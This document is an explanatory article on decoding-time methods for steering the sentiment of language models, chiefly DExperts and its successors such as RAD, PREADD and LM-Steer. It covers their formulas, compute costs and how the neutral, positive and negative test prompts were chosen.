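# Steering the sentiment of language models at decoding time: DExperts, its successors and how they are evaluated

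## Language models, sentiment and control during decoding

Sentiment steering means making a language model write text that sounds positive or negative, as the user chooses. It is one case of attribute steering, where the chosen property can also be a topic, a level of formality or the absence of insults. In their survey *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2024) say that any such method must produce text that shows the chosen property and stays fluent, helpful and varied.

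Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, set the test that later sentiment methods have reused. Their base model, meaning the model being steered, was GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter OpenAI model. They adjusted its output as it generated text, without changing its weights (the numbers that training fixes). Researchers call this a decoding-time method because decoding is the step that turns a model's scores into text. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and is tiny by the standards of 2026, and the rival methods described below come from the same few years.

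### Tokens, logits and sampling

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary; the pieces allow the model to spell out rare words. Given the text so far, the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, which means tens of thousands of scores at each step. The softmax function turns these scores z into probabilities that add up to 1:

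pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

A program then draws one token at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Suppose that after "The film was" only three tokens are possible, with logits of 2 for "great", 1 for "long" and 0 for "dull". Softmax gives them probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding 2 to the logit of "dull" raises its probability to 0.42, the same as "great", and lowers that of "long" to 0.16. Adding a number to a logit multiplies that token's probability relative to all the others, and many steering methods use this property. A temperature setting instead divides every logit by the same constant before the softmax. Values below 1 favor the top tokens more strongly, and values above 1 make the probabilities more even. Liu and colleagues kept the temperature at 1.

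Searching for the most probable text can make a language model repeat itself, which is one reason to draw tokens at random instead. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which GPT-2 Large continues an opening about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. Beam search, a procedure that looks for high-probability sequences, produced the name of a Mexican university over and over. Unrestricted random drawing drifted into gibberish. Holtzman and colleagues attributed the gibberish to an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens, each improbable by itself, which together have enough probability that the program repeatedly draws one of them.

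The remedy is to cut off the tail before drawing. In top-k sampling, the program keeps the k most probable tokens, rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, and draws from those. *Hierarchical Neural Story Generation* (Fan, Lewis and Dauphin, 2018) used k = 10 to write short stories. But a fixed k fits some contexts badly. Hundreds of nouns may be reasonable after a generic opening, so k = 10 makes the text bland. Very few tokens make sense after "The capital of Australia is", so a large k lets in wrong ones. Nucleus sampling, proposed by Holtzman and colleagues, varies the number of tokens by keeping the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities sum to at least a chosen value p. With p = 0.9 and four tokens at 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, it keeps the first three and rescales them to about 0.53, 0.32 and 0.16.

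For some years, nobody had a good explanation of why this worked. In *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Finlayson, Koller and Sabharwal (2023) proved that discarding tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every token drawn has a nonzero probability in real language. The threshold necessarily discards some legitimate tokens too. Liu and colleagues used nucleus sampling with p = 0.9 throughout and stopped each continuation (the text a model writes after a prompt) at 20 tokens.

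### Sentiment as a two-way label

In this research, sentiment means polarity, or whether a text is positive or negative. Even a dry news sentence, or a review that praises the acting but criticizes the plot, must be labeled one or the other. A sentiment classifier chooses the label. This model is trained on human-labeled examples and returns a probability for each label, usually through a softmax over the labels rather than the vocabulary.

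A sentiment classifier that only counts cheerful and gloomy words can fail on cases like negation. In *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*, Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013) took 21 positive sentences and their negated forms and checked whether classifiers reversed their verdict. A classifier that relied on counts of words and word pairs did so correctly 19% of the time, compared with 71% for their own neural network, which built up the meaning of a sentence phrase by phrase.

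The training data for that network became the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which appears throughout the steering literature. It contains 11,855 sentences from movie reviews on Rotten Tomatoes. Socher and colleagues split the sentences into 215,154 phrases, had three people rate each phrase on a slider, and grouped the ratings into five classes from very negative to very positive. Researchers call this version SST-5. The two-class version, SST-2, drops the neutral sentences, about a fifth of the total, and keeps 9,613. *GLUE* (2018), a benchmark of nine language-understanding tasks, includes SST-2 with labels for whole sentences only.

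Liu and colleagues trained the positive and negative models behind DExperts on SST-5. They describe the items as movie reviews, though they are single sentences. Their appendix lists 4,963 positive and 4,650 negative items, averaging about 23 tokens each. The total of 9,613 matches the number of non-neutral sentences in the treebank, which suggests that they used all of them, including those that Socher and colleagues had set aside for testing classifiers.

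OpenWebText, the other recurring corpus, is far larger and has no sentiment labels. It is an open replication of WebText, the private collection on which OpenAI trained GPT-2. According to OpenWebText2's *WebText Background*, the documentation of a later corpus, OpenAI gathered pages that Reddit users had linked in posts with a score of 3 or more, up to December 2017. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues published the replication in *OpenWebText* (2020). They downloaded the linked pages, filtered out those not in English, removed near-duplicates and dropped anything under 128 tokens. The result has 8,013,769 documents and takes up 38 gigabytes, according to UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Open Web Text Corpus* (2019). Liu and colleagues drew their test prompts from OpenWebText to see whether models tuned on movie reviews could control sentiment in other kinds of text. These prompts also resemble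 the text that GPT-2, the base model, was trained on.

### Why steer during decoding

The direct way to get positive text is to train for it, either by building a new model or by fine-tuning an existing one on positive examples. Liang and colleagues divide the field into methods that act during training and methods that act at inference, when the finished model runs.

Researchers most often argued for the second kind on grounds of cost. By 2021 the largest language models had 175 billion parameters or more, and few university groups could retrain them. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, fine-tuned each of their small guiding sentiment models on one graphics card in half a minute to about three minutes. They also pointed out that some base models were reachable only through a company's interface. OpenAI's interface for GPT-3 gave no access to the model's internals, but it showed the 100 most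 probable next tokens, which was enough for a method that works on output scores.

Another attraction was that the guiding model could be reused. If it needs only the base model's scores, a researcher can switch to a larger base model that splits text into the same tokens. The user can also change the strength of the effect at any time. Liu and colleagues illustrate the range with marketing copy that is aggressively positive and a chatbot that is merely friendly.

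DExperts reduces the training needed but makes every text slower to generate. On the same hardware, Liu and colleagues measured 0.09 seconds for a 20-token continuation without steering and 0.19 to 0.33 seconds with DExperts, depending on the size of the guiding models. A retrained model runs at the original speed, so retraining might well be better for anyone who steers the same model toward the same sentiment millions of times.

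A cruder option, which needs neither retraining nor steering, is to generate several texts and keep the best. In *Plug and Play Language Models*, Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) had people judge whether texts had the target sentiment. Single unsteered samples did 19% of the time. Picking the best of several unsteered samples raised this to 42%, slightly above the 40% that their steering method reached with one sample. Combining steering and picking reached 74%. But picking depends on the base model producing some suitable candidates, and after a strongly negative prompt it may produce none.

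### The methods before DExperts

**Continued pretraining (DAPT).** In *Don't Stop Pretraining*, Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues (2020) set out to improve classifiers. They found that RoBERTa classified scientific papers, news and reviews more accurately after further training on unlabeled text from the same field, a procedure they named domain-adaptive pretraining. On one task, labeling the purpose of citations in computer science papers, the score rose from 63.0 to 75.4. Liu and colleagues turned the procedure into a steering baseline by treating sentiment as a field. They used a sentiment classifier to select the most positive 2% and the most negative 2% of documents in OpenWebText, then trained GPT-2 Large further on each set. This produced two models with no setting for steering strength. The same classifier later judged the outputs, which if anything should have helped this baseline.

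**Control codes (CTRL).** For *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained a model of 1.63 billion parameters from scratch on 140 gigabytes of text. They put a code in front of each passage naming its source, such as Wikipedia, Amazon reviews or a particular Reddit forum. The model learned the probability of a text given its code, so a user steers it by typing a code. "Reviews Rating: 5.0" produces praise for a hair product, and "Reviews Rating: 1.0" produces a complaint about a flimsy phone case. Liu and colleagues used these two codes for their sentiment tests. Training took about two weeks on 256 processor cores, and the set of codes was fixed once it ended. The sentiment codes are also tied to product reviews, so a user who wants a cheerful news story has no code for cheerfulness alone.

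**Classifier gradients (PPLM).** Dathathri and colleagues left the base model's weights unchanged and altered its internal state during writing. A model of this type stores a set of vectors for each token it has processed, and later predictions depend on them. Call the stored vectors H. A small classifier, a single layer trained on SST-5, reads the model's internal state and estimates the probability of the wanted sentiment a. The program computes the gradient, the direction of change in H that would raise this estimate fastest, and moves a step of size s that way:

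ΔH ← ΔH + s · ∇log p(a | H + ΔH) / ‖∇log p(a | H + ΔH)‖^γ

Here γ controls how much the gradient's length affects each step. After 3 to 10 such steps, the program recomputes the logits from the shifted vectors, draws a token, and repeats the process for the next one. On its own, this procedure soon produces nonsense that the classifier scores highly, so Dathathri and colleagues added a term that keeps the new probabilities close to the original ones. Setting the steering strength to zero recovers the original model. The extra passes make PPLM slow. Liu and colleagues measured 25 seconds per continuation and therefore ran it on only a tenth of their prompts. They also had to retrain the classifier for GPT-2 Large, because it takes the internal states of one particular model as input. They chose PPLM's settings on twenty prompts from a separate experiment on toxic language and lacked the resources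 to repeat the search for sentiment, so their comparison may well understate how well PPLM can steer sentiment.

**Class-conditional models and Bayes' rule (GeDi).** Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, started from a model with control codes, like CTRL but smaller, and used it as a classifier. The model can compute how probable a text is under the code "positive" and how probable under the code "negative". If both sentiments are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

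P(positive | text) = P(text | positive) / [P(text | positive) + P(text | negative)]

Suppose the next token "wonderful" has probability 0.04 under the positive code and 0.01 under the negative. Taken alone, it scores 0.8. A token such as "cinematic", at 0.03 under both, scores 0.5, so the bias toward movie talk from training on movie reviews cancels out. The full version scores the whole text so far and adjusts for its length. GeDi then multiplies the base model's probability for each token by this score raised to a power ω, which sets the strength of the steering, and filters out low-scoring tokens. Two passes through the small model cover the entire vocabulary, whereas an ordinary classifier would need a pass for every candidate token. Krause and colleagues guided a base model of 1.5 billion parameters with one of 345 million, and generation was more than 30 times faster than with PPLM.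 The small model tended to turn any prompt into a movie review when it wrote by itself, but when used as a guide it changed the tone without changing the subject. Liu and colleagues ran GeDi with the released models, which were trained on IMDb reviews. Retraining on SST-5, the data DExperts used, gave slightly worse control, so the difference in training data does not seem to have put GeDi at a disadvantage.

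*FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) was published at about the same time as DExperts, and Liu and colleagues mention the method without testing it. Like GeDi, FUDGE multiplies the base model's probabilities by a classifier's score, but Yang and Klein trained the classifier on unfinished texts. They cut off each training example at every possible point and gave every fragment the label of the complete text, so the score estimates whether the text will have the property once it ends. In one test, the program had to complete a couplet in ten syllables with a rhyme for "fear". After seven syllables, it wrote "pretty clear" instead of just "clear", which put the rhyme on the tenth syllable. To save time, FUDGE scores only the base model's 200 most probable tokens at each step. Yang and Klein tested it on poetry, topics and formality in translation, but not on sentiment. GeDi and FUDGE both estimate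 how likely the text is to belong to the wanted class, whereas DExperts skips that estimate and adds the difference between two other models' logits directly to the base model's logits.

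## How DExperts and later methods change the next token

DExperts runs three language models on the same text. The base model produces the logits z. A second model, tuned on positive text, produces z⁺, and a third, tuned on negative text, produces z⁻. Liu and colleagues call the second model the expert and the third the anti-expert. The program combines the three outputs as

P̃ = softmax(z + α(z⁺ − z⁻))

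and draws the next token from the resulting probabilities. It appends that token, passes the longer text to all three models and starts again. The number α is the steering strength. At 0 the base model writes as usual, and at positive values the text becomes more positive. At negative values the two tuned models swap roles, so one pair serves both directions.

### The formula as a product of probabilities

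A token's logit equals the logarithm of its probability plus a constant that is the same for the whole vocabulary, and the softmax cancels such constants. The formula is therefore equivalent to

P̃(token) ∝ P(token) × [P⁺(token) / P⁻(token)]^α

where ∝ means that the program still has to rescale the results so that they add up to 1. The base model's probability is multiplied by a factor that depends on how much more probable the token is under the expert than under the anti-expert. As in GeDi, the bias toward movie talk cancels out: both tuned models make "film" more probable than the base model does, but the ratio between them stays near 1.

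Suppose that only three tokens are possible after some prompt:

| | "wonderful" | "long" | "awful" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, P | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Expert, P⁺ | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Anti-expert, P⁻ | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Ratio P⁺/P⁻ | 6 | 1 | 1/6 |
| Result at α = 0 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Result at α = 1 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Result at α = 3.2 | 0.996 | 0.004 | 0.00001 |

At α = 1, the products are 0.30 × 6 = 1.80 for "wonderful", 0.40 for "long" and 0.05 for "awful". Dividing each by their total, 2.25, gives the probabilities in the table. At α = 3.2, the value Liu and colleagues used for sentiment, the ratio of 6 becomes 6^3.2, or about 309, and "wonderful" gets more than 99% of the probability. At α = −3.2, "awful" does. "Long" was the most likely word under the base model, and the tuned models give it equal probability, but its final probability is close to zero because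 the product for the favored word is so much larger.

The exponent also amplifies weak preferences. If the expert makes a token only twice as probable as the anti-expert does, the token's weight grows about ninefold at α = 3.2. Liu and colleagues wanted to exploit these weak preferences, and they give an example from toxic language: after "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed", a model tuned on toxic comments gives more weight to "her" than to "his". Neither word is offensive, so a list of banned words would miss the difference.

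### Truncation before steering

A large exponent can cause unsuitable tokens to be sampled from the unreliable tail of the base model's distribution. If a token has a base probability of 1 in 100,000 and the expert happens to make it 20 times as probable as the anti-expert does, α = 3.2 multiplies its weight by about 14,600, to 0.15, which is high enough for it to be sampled instead of a sensible word.

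Liu and colleagues therefore remove the base model's low-probability tokens first. They keep the tokens that nucleus sampling with p = 0.9 would keep from the base model and set every other logit to minus infinity. They then add α(z⁺ − z⁻) and sample from the result without truncating it again. A token outside the base model's nucleus can't be sampled, however probable it is under the expert.

This order protects fluency but limits the steering. If every word in the nucleus after a grim opening is grim, no value of α can produce a cheerful one. Steering toward a cheerful word is then possible only at a later step where the base model's nucleus contains one, and the tests allow only 20 tokens.

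### What DExperts needs

The expert and the anti-expert are ordinary language models, not classifiers. Liu and colleagues further trained GPT-2 to predict the next token, using the positive and very positive sentences in SST-5 for the expert and the negative and very negative ones for the anti-expert. They tried three sizes of GPT-2, with 124, 355 and 774 million parameters, and made three passes over the data. Each set of sentences has only about 110,000 tokens. If each training batch held 512 blocks of 128 tokens, as Liu and colleagues' settings suggest, three passes amount to about six weight updates.

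The DExperts paper used far more data for toxicity than for sentiment, about 160,000 toxic comments and 1.4 million others, and tested how much of it the method needed. With about 650 comments for each model, DExperts already reduced toxicity to about the level GeDi reached, and more data improved the result further. The paper did not repeat this test for sentiment.

DExperts uses α = ±3.2, chosen after trying values from −3.4 to 3.4 on 1,000 of the test prompts. Values further from zero reduced fluency more, with smaller and smaller gains in the target sentiment.

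DExperts needs only the logits of the base model's top tokens at each step. The three models must share a vocabulary because DExperts adds their logits token by token.

Each model also has to run at every step, which makes DExperts slower than unsteered generation. In Liu and colleagues' toxicity tests, a continuation took 0.240 seconds with the medium pair and 0.276 seconds with GeDi, whose guiding model was the same size.

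One variant drops the expert and lets the base model take its place, so that z⁺ = z and the formula becomes

P̃ = softmax((1 + α)z − αz⁻)

Using only an anti-expert removes the need to collect examples of the wanted text. For sentiment, Liu and colleagues used α = ±2.0 with this variant, taking a negative anti-expert for positive text and a positive one for negative text. In the three-token example, α = 2 would give probabilities of 0.77, 0.20 and 0.02, which looks nearly as good as the full method at α = 1. But the variant also suppresses words that are common in both positive and negative reviews. Suppose "film" has a probability of 0.02 under the base model and 0.10 under both tuned models. The full method leaves its weight unchanged, while the variant multiplies it by (0.02/0.10)², or 0.04, and so steers away from discussing films as well as from negativity. Liu and colleagues give a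 similar reason for including a non-toxic expert in their toxicity tests, saying that the contrast with the toxic anti-expert is more useful because both cover the same kind of comments.

Liu and colleagues also tried the formula on rewriting, in a system they present as preliminary. They replaced the base model with BART, a model trained to reconstruct its input, and kept the sentiment experts. At α = −3.5, "Oatmilk is tasty and good for the environment" became "Oatmilk is toxic and bad for the environment". At α = 2, a review that praised the food and complained about rude staff was shortened to "A very nice restaurant".

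### RAD: a score for every candidate

*Reward-Augmented Decoding* (RAD; Deng and Raffel, 2023) uses a single scoring model instead of the pair of tuned models. Deng and Raffel built this model from GPT-2 Small. They replaced the final layer, which produces a logit for every token in the vocabulary, with one that outputs a single reward between 0 and 1 for how well a text shows the wanted property.

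At each step the program takes the k most probable tokens from the base model and appends each of them in turn to the text so far. The reward model scores the k resulting texts. If ρ stands for the list of scores, the new probabilities are

softmax(z + βρ)

over those k candidates, where β is the steering strength. Adding βρ to a logit multiplies the token's weight by e^(βρ), so only differences between the scores matter. Give the three tokens from the earlier example rewards of 0.55, 0.50 and 0.45. With β = 30, a gap of 0.05 multiplies relative weight by about 4.5, and the probabilities change from 0.30, 0.40 and 0.30 to 0.74, 0.22 and 0.04. Deng and Raffel tried values of β from 10 to 60 for sentiment, with 20 or 50 candidates.

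The reward model has to judge unfinished texts, so its training covers every stage of a text. For a training text of l tokens with the true label r̂, let rₜ be the model's prediction after t tokens. The loss, which training tries to make small, is

L = Σₜ t(rₜ − r̂)² / S, with S = l(l + 1)/2

RAD's training loss gives later predictions more weight. In a positive review of four tokens, where the target is 1, the squared errors have weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. A model that predicts 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9 has a loss of 0.073, mostly from the first two predictions. The classifier in Yang and Klein's FUDGE was also trained on fragments with the label of the complete text. FUDGE multiplies a token's probability by the classifier's estimate, so an estimate near zero practically rules the token out. In RAD, however, a reward of zero leaves the token's weight unchanged, and β sets how strongly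 a positive reward increases a token's weight.

Deng and Raffel reduced the computation needed to score k texts at every step by making the reward model one-directional, so the internal state for a token doesn't depend on the tokens after it. Appending a token leaves the earlier states unchanged, so the program can store them and process only the new token. Not counting the prompt, the reward model processes 400 tokens for 20 candidates and a 20-token continuation, compared with 4,200 without the stored states. For k candidates and m steps, the work grows with k × m instead of k × m². However, the stored states take up memory and the program has to copy them for each candidate, which reduces the number of texts a graphics card can generate at once.

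For sentiment, Deng and Raffel trained the reward model with five passes over Amazon Polarity, a collection of millions of product reviews, and then ten over SST-2. DExperts used fewer than 10,000 training sentences, so comparing the two methods partly means comparing their training sets.

RAD needs only the top-k logits from the base model. In principle, the base model and the reward model could split text into different tokens, since the reward model scores whole texts. Deng and Raffel tested this by using the GPT-2 reward model to steer Meta's LLaMA models away from toxicity. Toxicity fell, but by less than when they steered GPT-2 Large at similar settings. They suspect that the mismatched tokens distorted the scores, and they recommend a small reward model from the same family as the base model.

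### Low-rank reward models

The computation RAD needs still grows with the number of candidates, because each one has to pass through all the layers of the reward model. DExperts avoids this because each expert processes the text so far once and returns logits for the entire vocabulary. In *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation*, Troshin, Niculae and Fokkens (2024) changed RAD's reward model so that it also scores all the candidates after processing the text once.

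Their version processes only the text so far, x, and summarizes it as a list of d numbers, h(x). It then scores each possible next token v as

r(v | x) = ⟨h(x), w⟩ + ⟨h(x), W e(v)⟩

The brackets stand for a dot product, which multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds the results. The first term is a baseline rating of the text so far, and the second is an estimate of how much v would change it. The token's embedding, e(v), is a list of numbers that represents it in the model's output layer, and training sets the values of the list w and the square table W. This method needs only one pass through the reward model for any number of candidates, whereas RAD needs k passes.

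Reducing the computation limits which rewards the model can express. The rewards form a table with a row for every possible opening and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The table's rank is the smallest number of rows from which one can build all the others by scaling and adding. In the model that uses less computation, the rank cannot exceed d, which is 768 for GPT-2 Small, while the vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens. Some rules need a higher rank, such as Troshin and colleagues' example of a filter that accepts particular pairings of first and last names. Each new first name can require a row that one cannot build from the others, so the rank grows with the length of the list of names.

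Sentiment appears to need a much lower rank. Troshin and colleagues computed complete rows of the reward table for a trained RAD model and found that the rank tended to stay below d. They also estimated that a table with a rank under 256 could fit the training labels with an average squared error of 0.001. Both findings concern the Amazon reviews and a set of toxic comments, and Troshin and colleagues warn that they may not hold for other data.

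The model that uses less compute was trained in two ways, either directly on the labeled reviews or by distillation, in which it learned to reproduce the scores of a RAD model that had to be trained or downloaded first. Distillation provides a steadier target. An opening like "This is" begins both good and bad reviews, so a model trained on labels has to learn the average, which RAD has already learned.

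In both cases, an added penalty pulls the second term toward zero for tokens drawn at random. A token with no bearing on sentiment then receives only the baseline. When all candidates receive the same score, the softmax cancels it and the base model's probabilities do not change. In toxicity tests, the text was less fluent without this penalty.

### PREADD: the base model as its own expert

All the methods so far require labeled text and a second model. Pei, Yang and Klein (2023), in *PREADD*, needed neither. Their program runs the base model twice at each step, once on the text so far and once on the same text with an instruction in front of it. For positive sentiment the instruction was "The following text exhibits a very positive sentiment and/or opinion." The difference between the two outputs is

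d = log P(token | instruction, text) − log P(token | text)

and the program uses log P(token | text) + αd as the new logit. In terms of probabilities, this is

P̃(token) ∝ P(token | instruction, text)^α × P(token | text)^(1 − α)

The instruction has no effect when α is 0, and setting α to 1 gives ordinary prompting. Values above 1 amplify the instruction's effect. Suppose the instruction changes the probabilities of the three tokens from 0.30, 0.40 and 0.30 to 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15. At α = 2, the value that Pei and colleagues used for sentiment, the probabilities become 0.59, 0.35 and 0.07.

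A negative α steers the model away from the instruction, which was the method's original appeal. Pei and colleagues used OPT-6.7B, a 6.7-billion-parameter Meta model that had not been trained to follow instructions. Telling it not to write toxic text raised average toxicity on randomly chosen prompts from 0.152 to 0.200. When they instead put a sentence announcing toxic text before the prompt and set α = −1, toxicity fell to 0.134.

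PREADD's formula has the same structure as that of DExperts. With a positive α, the instructed base model is the expert and the plain base model is the anti-expert. With a negative α, PREADD matches the DExperts variant without an expert, and the instructed model is the anti-expert. Both models have the same weights, so their outputs differ only because of the instruction. The effect depends on the instruction's wording, and a user may have to try several versions.

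Pei and colleagues tested without truncation and found that text tended to degenerate when the magnitude of α exceeded about 2.5, because the exaggerated difference can raise the probability of nonsensical tokens. They suggest cutting off low-probability tokens first. Truncation may partly explain why DExperts tolerates an α of 3.2, although the two scales are not directly comparable.

PREADD requires no training, only access to the logits at every step. Its second run uses the base model itself, so it roughly doubles the computation, and the extra computation grows with the size of the base model. DExperts and RAD can keep their guiding models small even when the base model is large.

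### LM-Steer: a matrix on the output embeddings

Han, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models*, intervened in the last step of the base model's own calculation. A model like GPT-2 summarizes the text so far in a list of numbers c, the context vector. It computes each token's logit as the dot product of c with that token's output embedding e. LM-Steer replaces e with

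e + εWe

where W is a square table of learned numbers and ε is the steering strength. The logit of every token therefore changes by ε times the dot product of c with We.

An example with two numbers per embedding shows how this works. Let c be (2, 1), and let the embeddings be (1, 1) for "great" and (1, −1) for "dull". The logits are 3 and 1. Suppose W keeps the second number of an embedding and sets the first to zero. With ε = 0.5, the embeddings become (1, 1.5) and (1, −1.5), and the logits become 3.5 and 0.5, so the gap between the words widens from 2 to 3. With ε = −0.5, it narrows to 1. In a context with c = (2, 0), the same W has no effect. LM-Steer's effect therefore depends on context, unlike that of a simpler method Han and colleagues also tested, which adds the same bonus or penalty to a given token in every context.

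LM-Steer's change to the logit has the same algebraic form as the second term in Troshin and colleagues' reward model. But LM-Steer takes the context vector from the base model, which computes it anyway, so no second model has to run.

Han and colleagues trained W on the SST-5 sentences while keeping the base model frozen. They adjusted W to make the positive sentences as probable as possible with ε = 0.001 and the negative sentences as probable as possible with ε = −0.001. A second table, with the same sign in both cases, captured how movie reviews in general differ from GPT-2's training text. DExperts accounts for this difference by pairing an expert with an anti-expert. Training took 1,000 steps on one graphics card. For generation they used ε = ±0.005, a strength they had chosen in toxicity experiments.

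For GPT-2 Large, W is a 1,280 by 1,280 matrix. It holds 1.6 million numbers, about 0.2% of the size of the model. Steering made generation take 1.24 times as long. The user needs access to the output layer, so the method doesn't work on models whose interface returns only text or probabilities.

Han and colleagues also present a theorem that a change of style amounts to a linear transformation of the embeddings. The proof treats the language model as equivalent to a hidden Markov model, a much simpler statistical model of sequences, and leaves out the softmax. The theorem therefore gives a reason to try the method but doesn't guarantee that it will work on a real model. Han and colleagues expect the method to work for properties that depend on wording and to struggle with others, such as persuasive techniques that rest on logical reasoning.

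A trained W can be transferred to another model. One first fits a table H that converts the second model's embeddings into the first model's, using 4,000 tokens that both vocabularies contain. One then inserts HᵀWH into the second model, where Hᵀ is H with rows and columns exchanged. The conversion is imprecise, so Han and colleagues had to reduce the steering strength to a tenth to keep the text stable. They tested these transfers on toxicity, and part of the effect survived.

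### Quark: the retraining alternative

Papers on these methods often include a retrained model for comparison, usually *Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022). Quark changes the weights of GPT-2 Large by repeating three steps. First, the current model continues a set of training prompts, and a sentiment classifier gives each continuation a reward. Second, the program sorts all the continuations collected so far by reward into five equal groups and assigns each group a special token. Third, the model trains on texts from all five groups, each preceded by its group's token, and so learns what high-reward and low-reward texts look like. A penalty keeps its next-token probabilities close to those of the original GPT-2. In the next cycle, the model writes with the best group's token, which produces better training examples. Users later generate text with the same token. The method needs full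 access to the weights, and a finished model has no adjustable steering strength. Training took about 100 hours of graphics-card time, compared with minutes for the DExperts pair. The classifier that supplied Quark's rewards also later judged the results, an advantage that DExperts did not have.

### Running costs compared

Unlike retraining, the other methods add computation to every token, and the amount depends on the relative sizes of the models. Deng and Raffel estimated the computation required by counting arithmetic operations, once for GPT-2 Large and once for a LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters. In the table below, 1 stands for the unsteered base model. The last column gives measured times, calculated from Liu and colleagues' timings, except for the LM-Steer figure, which comes from Han and colleagues.

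| Method | Estimate, GPT-2 Large | Estimate, LLaMA 65B | Measured time, GPT-2 Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| LM-Steer | – | – | 1.24 |
| GeDi | 1.9 | 1.01 | 2.9 |
| DExperts, large pair | 3.0 | 1.02 | 3.6 |
| RAD, 20 candidates | 3.4 | 1.03 | – |
| PPLM | 4.0 | 4.0 | 270 |

Estimated computation and measured time differ most for PPLM, for which Deng and Raffel counted one adjustment of the internal state per token, while Liu and colleagues ran ten. Small models also take longer to run than their arithmetic suggests. By Deng and Raffel's count, DExperts with the small pair should need about 1.24 times as much computation as the base model, but it took twice as long.

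RAD's estimate assumes 20 candidates. Deng and Raffel also ran it with 50, which by the same arithmetic would take about 7 times as much compute as unsteered GPT-2 Large. With the low-rank reward model, the compute doesn't depend on the number of candidates.

When the base model has 65 billion parameters, a small guiding model adds almost no compute by comparison. For DExperts, though, the figure of 1.02 is hypothetical. It assumes experts built on GPT-2, whose logits can't be added to LLaMA's because the vocabularies differ. A working version would need small experts with LLaMA's vocabulary. Troshin and colleagues took this approach with their reward model, using TinyLLaMA, which has 1.1 billion parameters, to guide LLaMA-2 models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. Two experts of that size would add roughly 30% to the compute needed to run the 7-billion-parameter model.

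## How the neutral, positive and negative prompts were chosen

The opening of a text affects how hard it is to steer. It is much easier to continue "The painting" cheerfully than the opening of a scathing review. For their sentiment tests, Liu and colleagues collected 10,000 sentence openings from the web and sorted them by the sentiment of GPT-2 Large's unsteered continuations. Later researchers have sometimes used these prompts with base models other than GPT-2 Large.

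### From web pages to prompts

Liu and colleagues randomly sampled 100,000 documents from OpenWebText and split them into sentences. They cut each sentence in half and kept the first half as a prompt if it had 4 to 10 tokens, counting each word and punctuation mark as a token. The procedure follows that of RealToxicityPrompts, an earlier collection of sentence openings for testing whether language models produce toxic text.

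One number in the paper's description can't be right. The paper reports 140 million prompts, which would be 1,400 from every document. Across the whole corpus of 8 million documents, the average would be about 17, which is plausible for a web article. The researchers may have processed the full corpus, or one of the numbers may be a misprint. The discrepancy makes little difference to the test, because they then drew 100,000 prompts at random from the resulting pool.

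One of these prompts is "Trust in automation can only evolve from", the first seven tokens of a sentence of 14 or 15. For every prompt, GPT-2 Large wrote 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens, 2.5 million texts in all, and the judge classifier labeled each one positive or negative. Liu and colleagues then built three sets:

- 5,000 neutral prompts, with 12 or 13 positive continuations out of 25
- 2,500 negative prompts, with no positive continuations
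- 2,500 positive prompts, with 24 or 25 positive continuations

The neutral prompts are used to test steering in both directions. The negative prompts are used to test steering toward positive text, and the positive prompts to test steering toward negative text. The negative and positive prompts are opposing prompts because the base model alone would nearly always continue them with the opposite of the target sentiment.

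The rule is looser for positive prompts than for negative ones. The paper gives no reason, but it notes that more prompts leaned negative than positive, so there may have been too few prompts with 25 positive continuations. The other 90,000 prompts were not used in the test. They include every prompt with a mild lean, such as one with 8 positive continuations out of 25. The scores therefore cover only evenly balanced and extreme prompts, and an average over the three sets would not show how a method does on ordinary web sentences.

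### Neutral for one model and one classifier

The automation prompt is in the neutral set, although a reader might well find some distrust in it. "Neutral" refers to how one classifier labeled the text GPT-2 Large generated from the prompt, not to the prompt's own wording.

The classifier has only two labels, so an even split could come from 25 bland continuations, with 12 labeled positive and 13 negative, as well as from a mix of half enthusiastic and half hostile ones. Dathathri and colleagues saw a similar effect with their own prompts. Their classifier assigned the target sentiment to 52% of unsteered texts, about what chance would give, while human judges, who could also answer "neither", assigned it to only 19%.

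*Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) defined neutrality by content instead. It used Google's Gemini to produce 1,000 neutral sentences on 100 subtopics, for use in 11 languages. A manual check of 100 sentences found implicit sentiment in about 3%, for example in one about a departure board that showed a delayed flight. Prompts of this kind stay neutral whichever base model continues them, but a model that tends to write upbeat text will still do so after a neutral sentence, and anyone using such prompts has to measure that tendency separately.

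The same applies to the DExperts prompts when the base model changes. Suppose a newer model gives 70% positive continuations on the neutral set, where GPT-2 Large gives 50%. A method that reaches 94% would then gain 24 percentage points with the newer model and 44 with GPT-2 Large. In the negative direction, the newer model would start with 30% of its texts on target instead of 50%. A score on these prompts is therefore hard to interpret without the unsteered score of the same base model, and no such unsteered score seems to have been published for a newer model.

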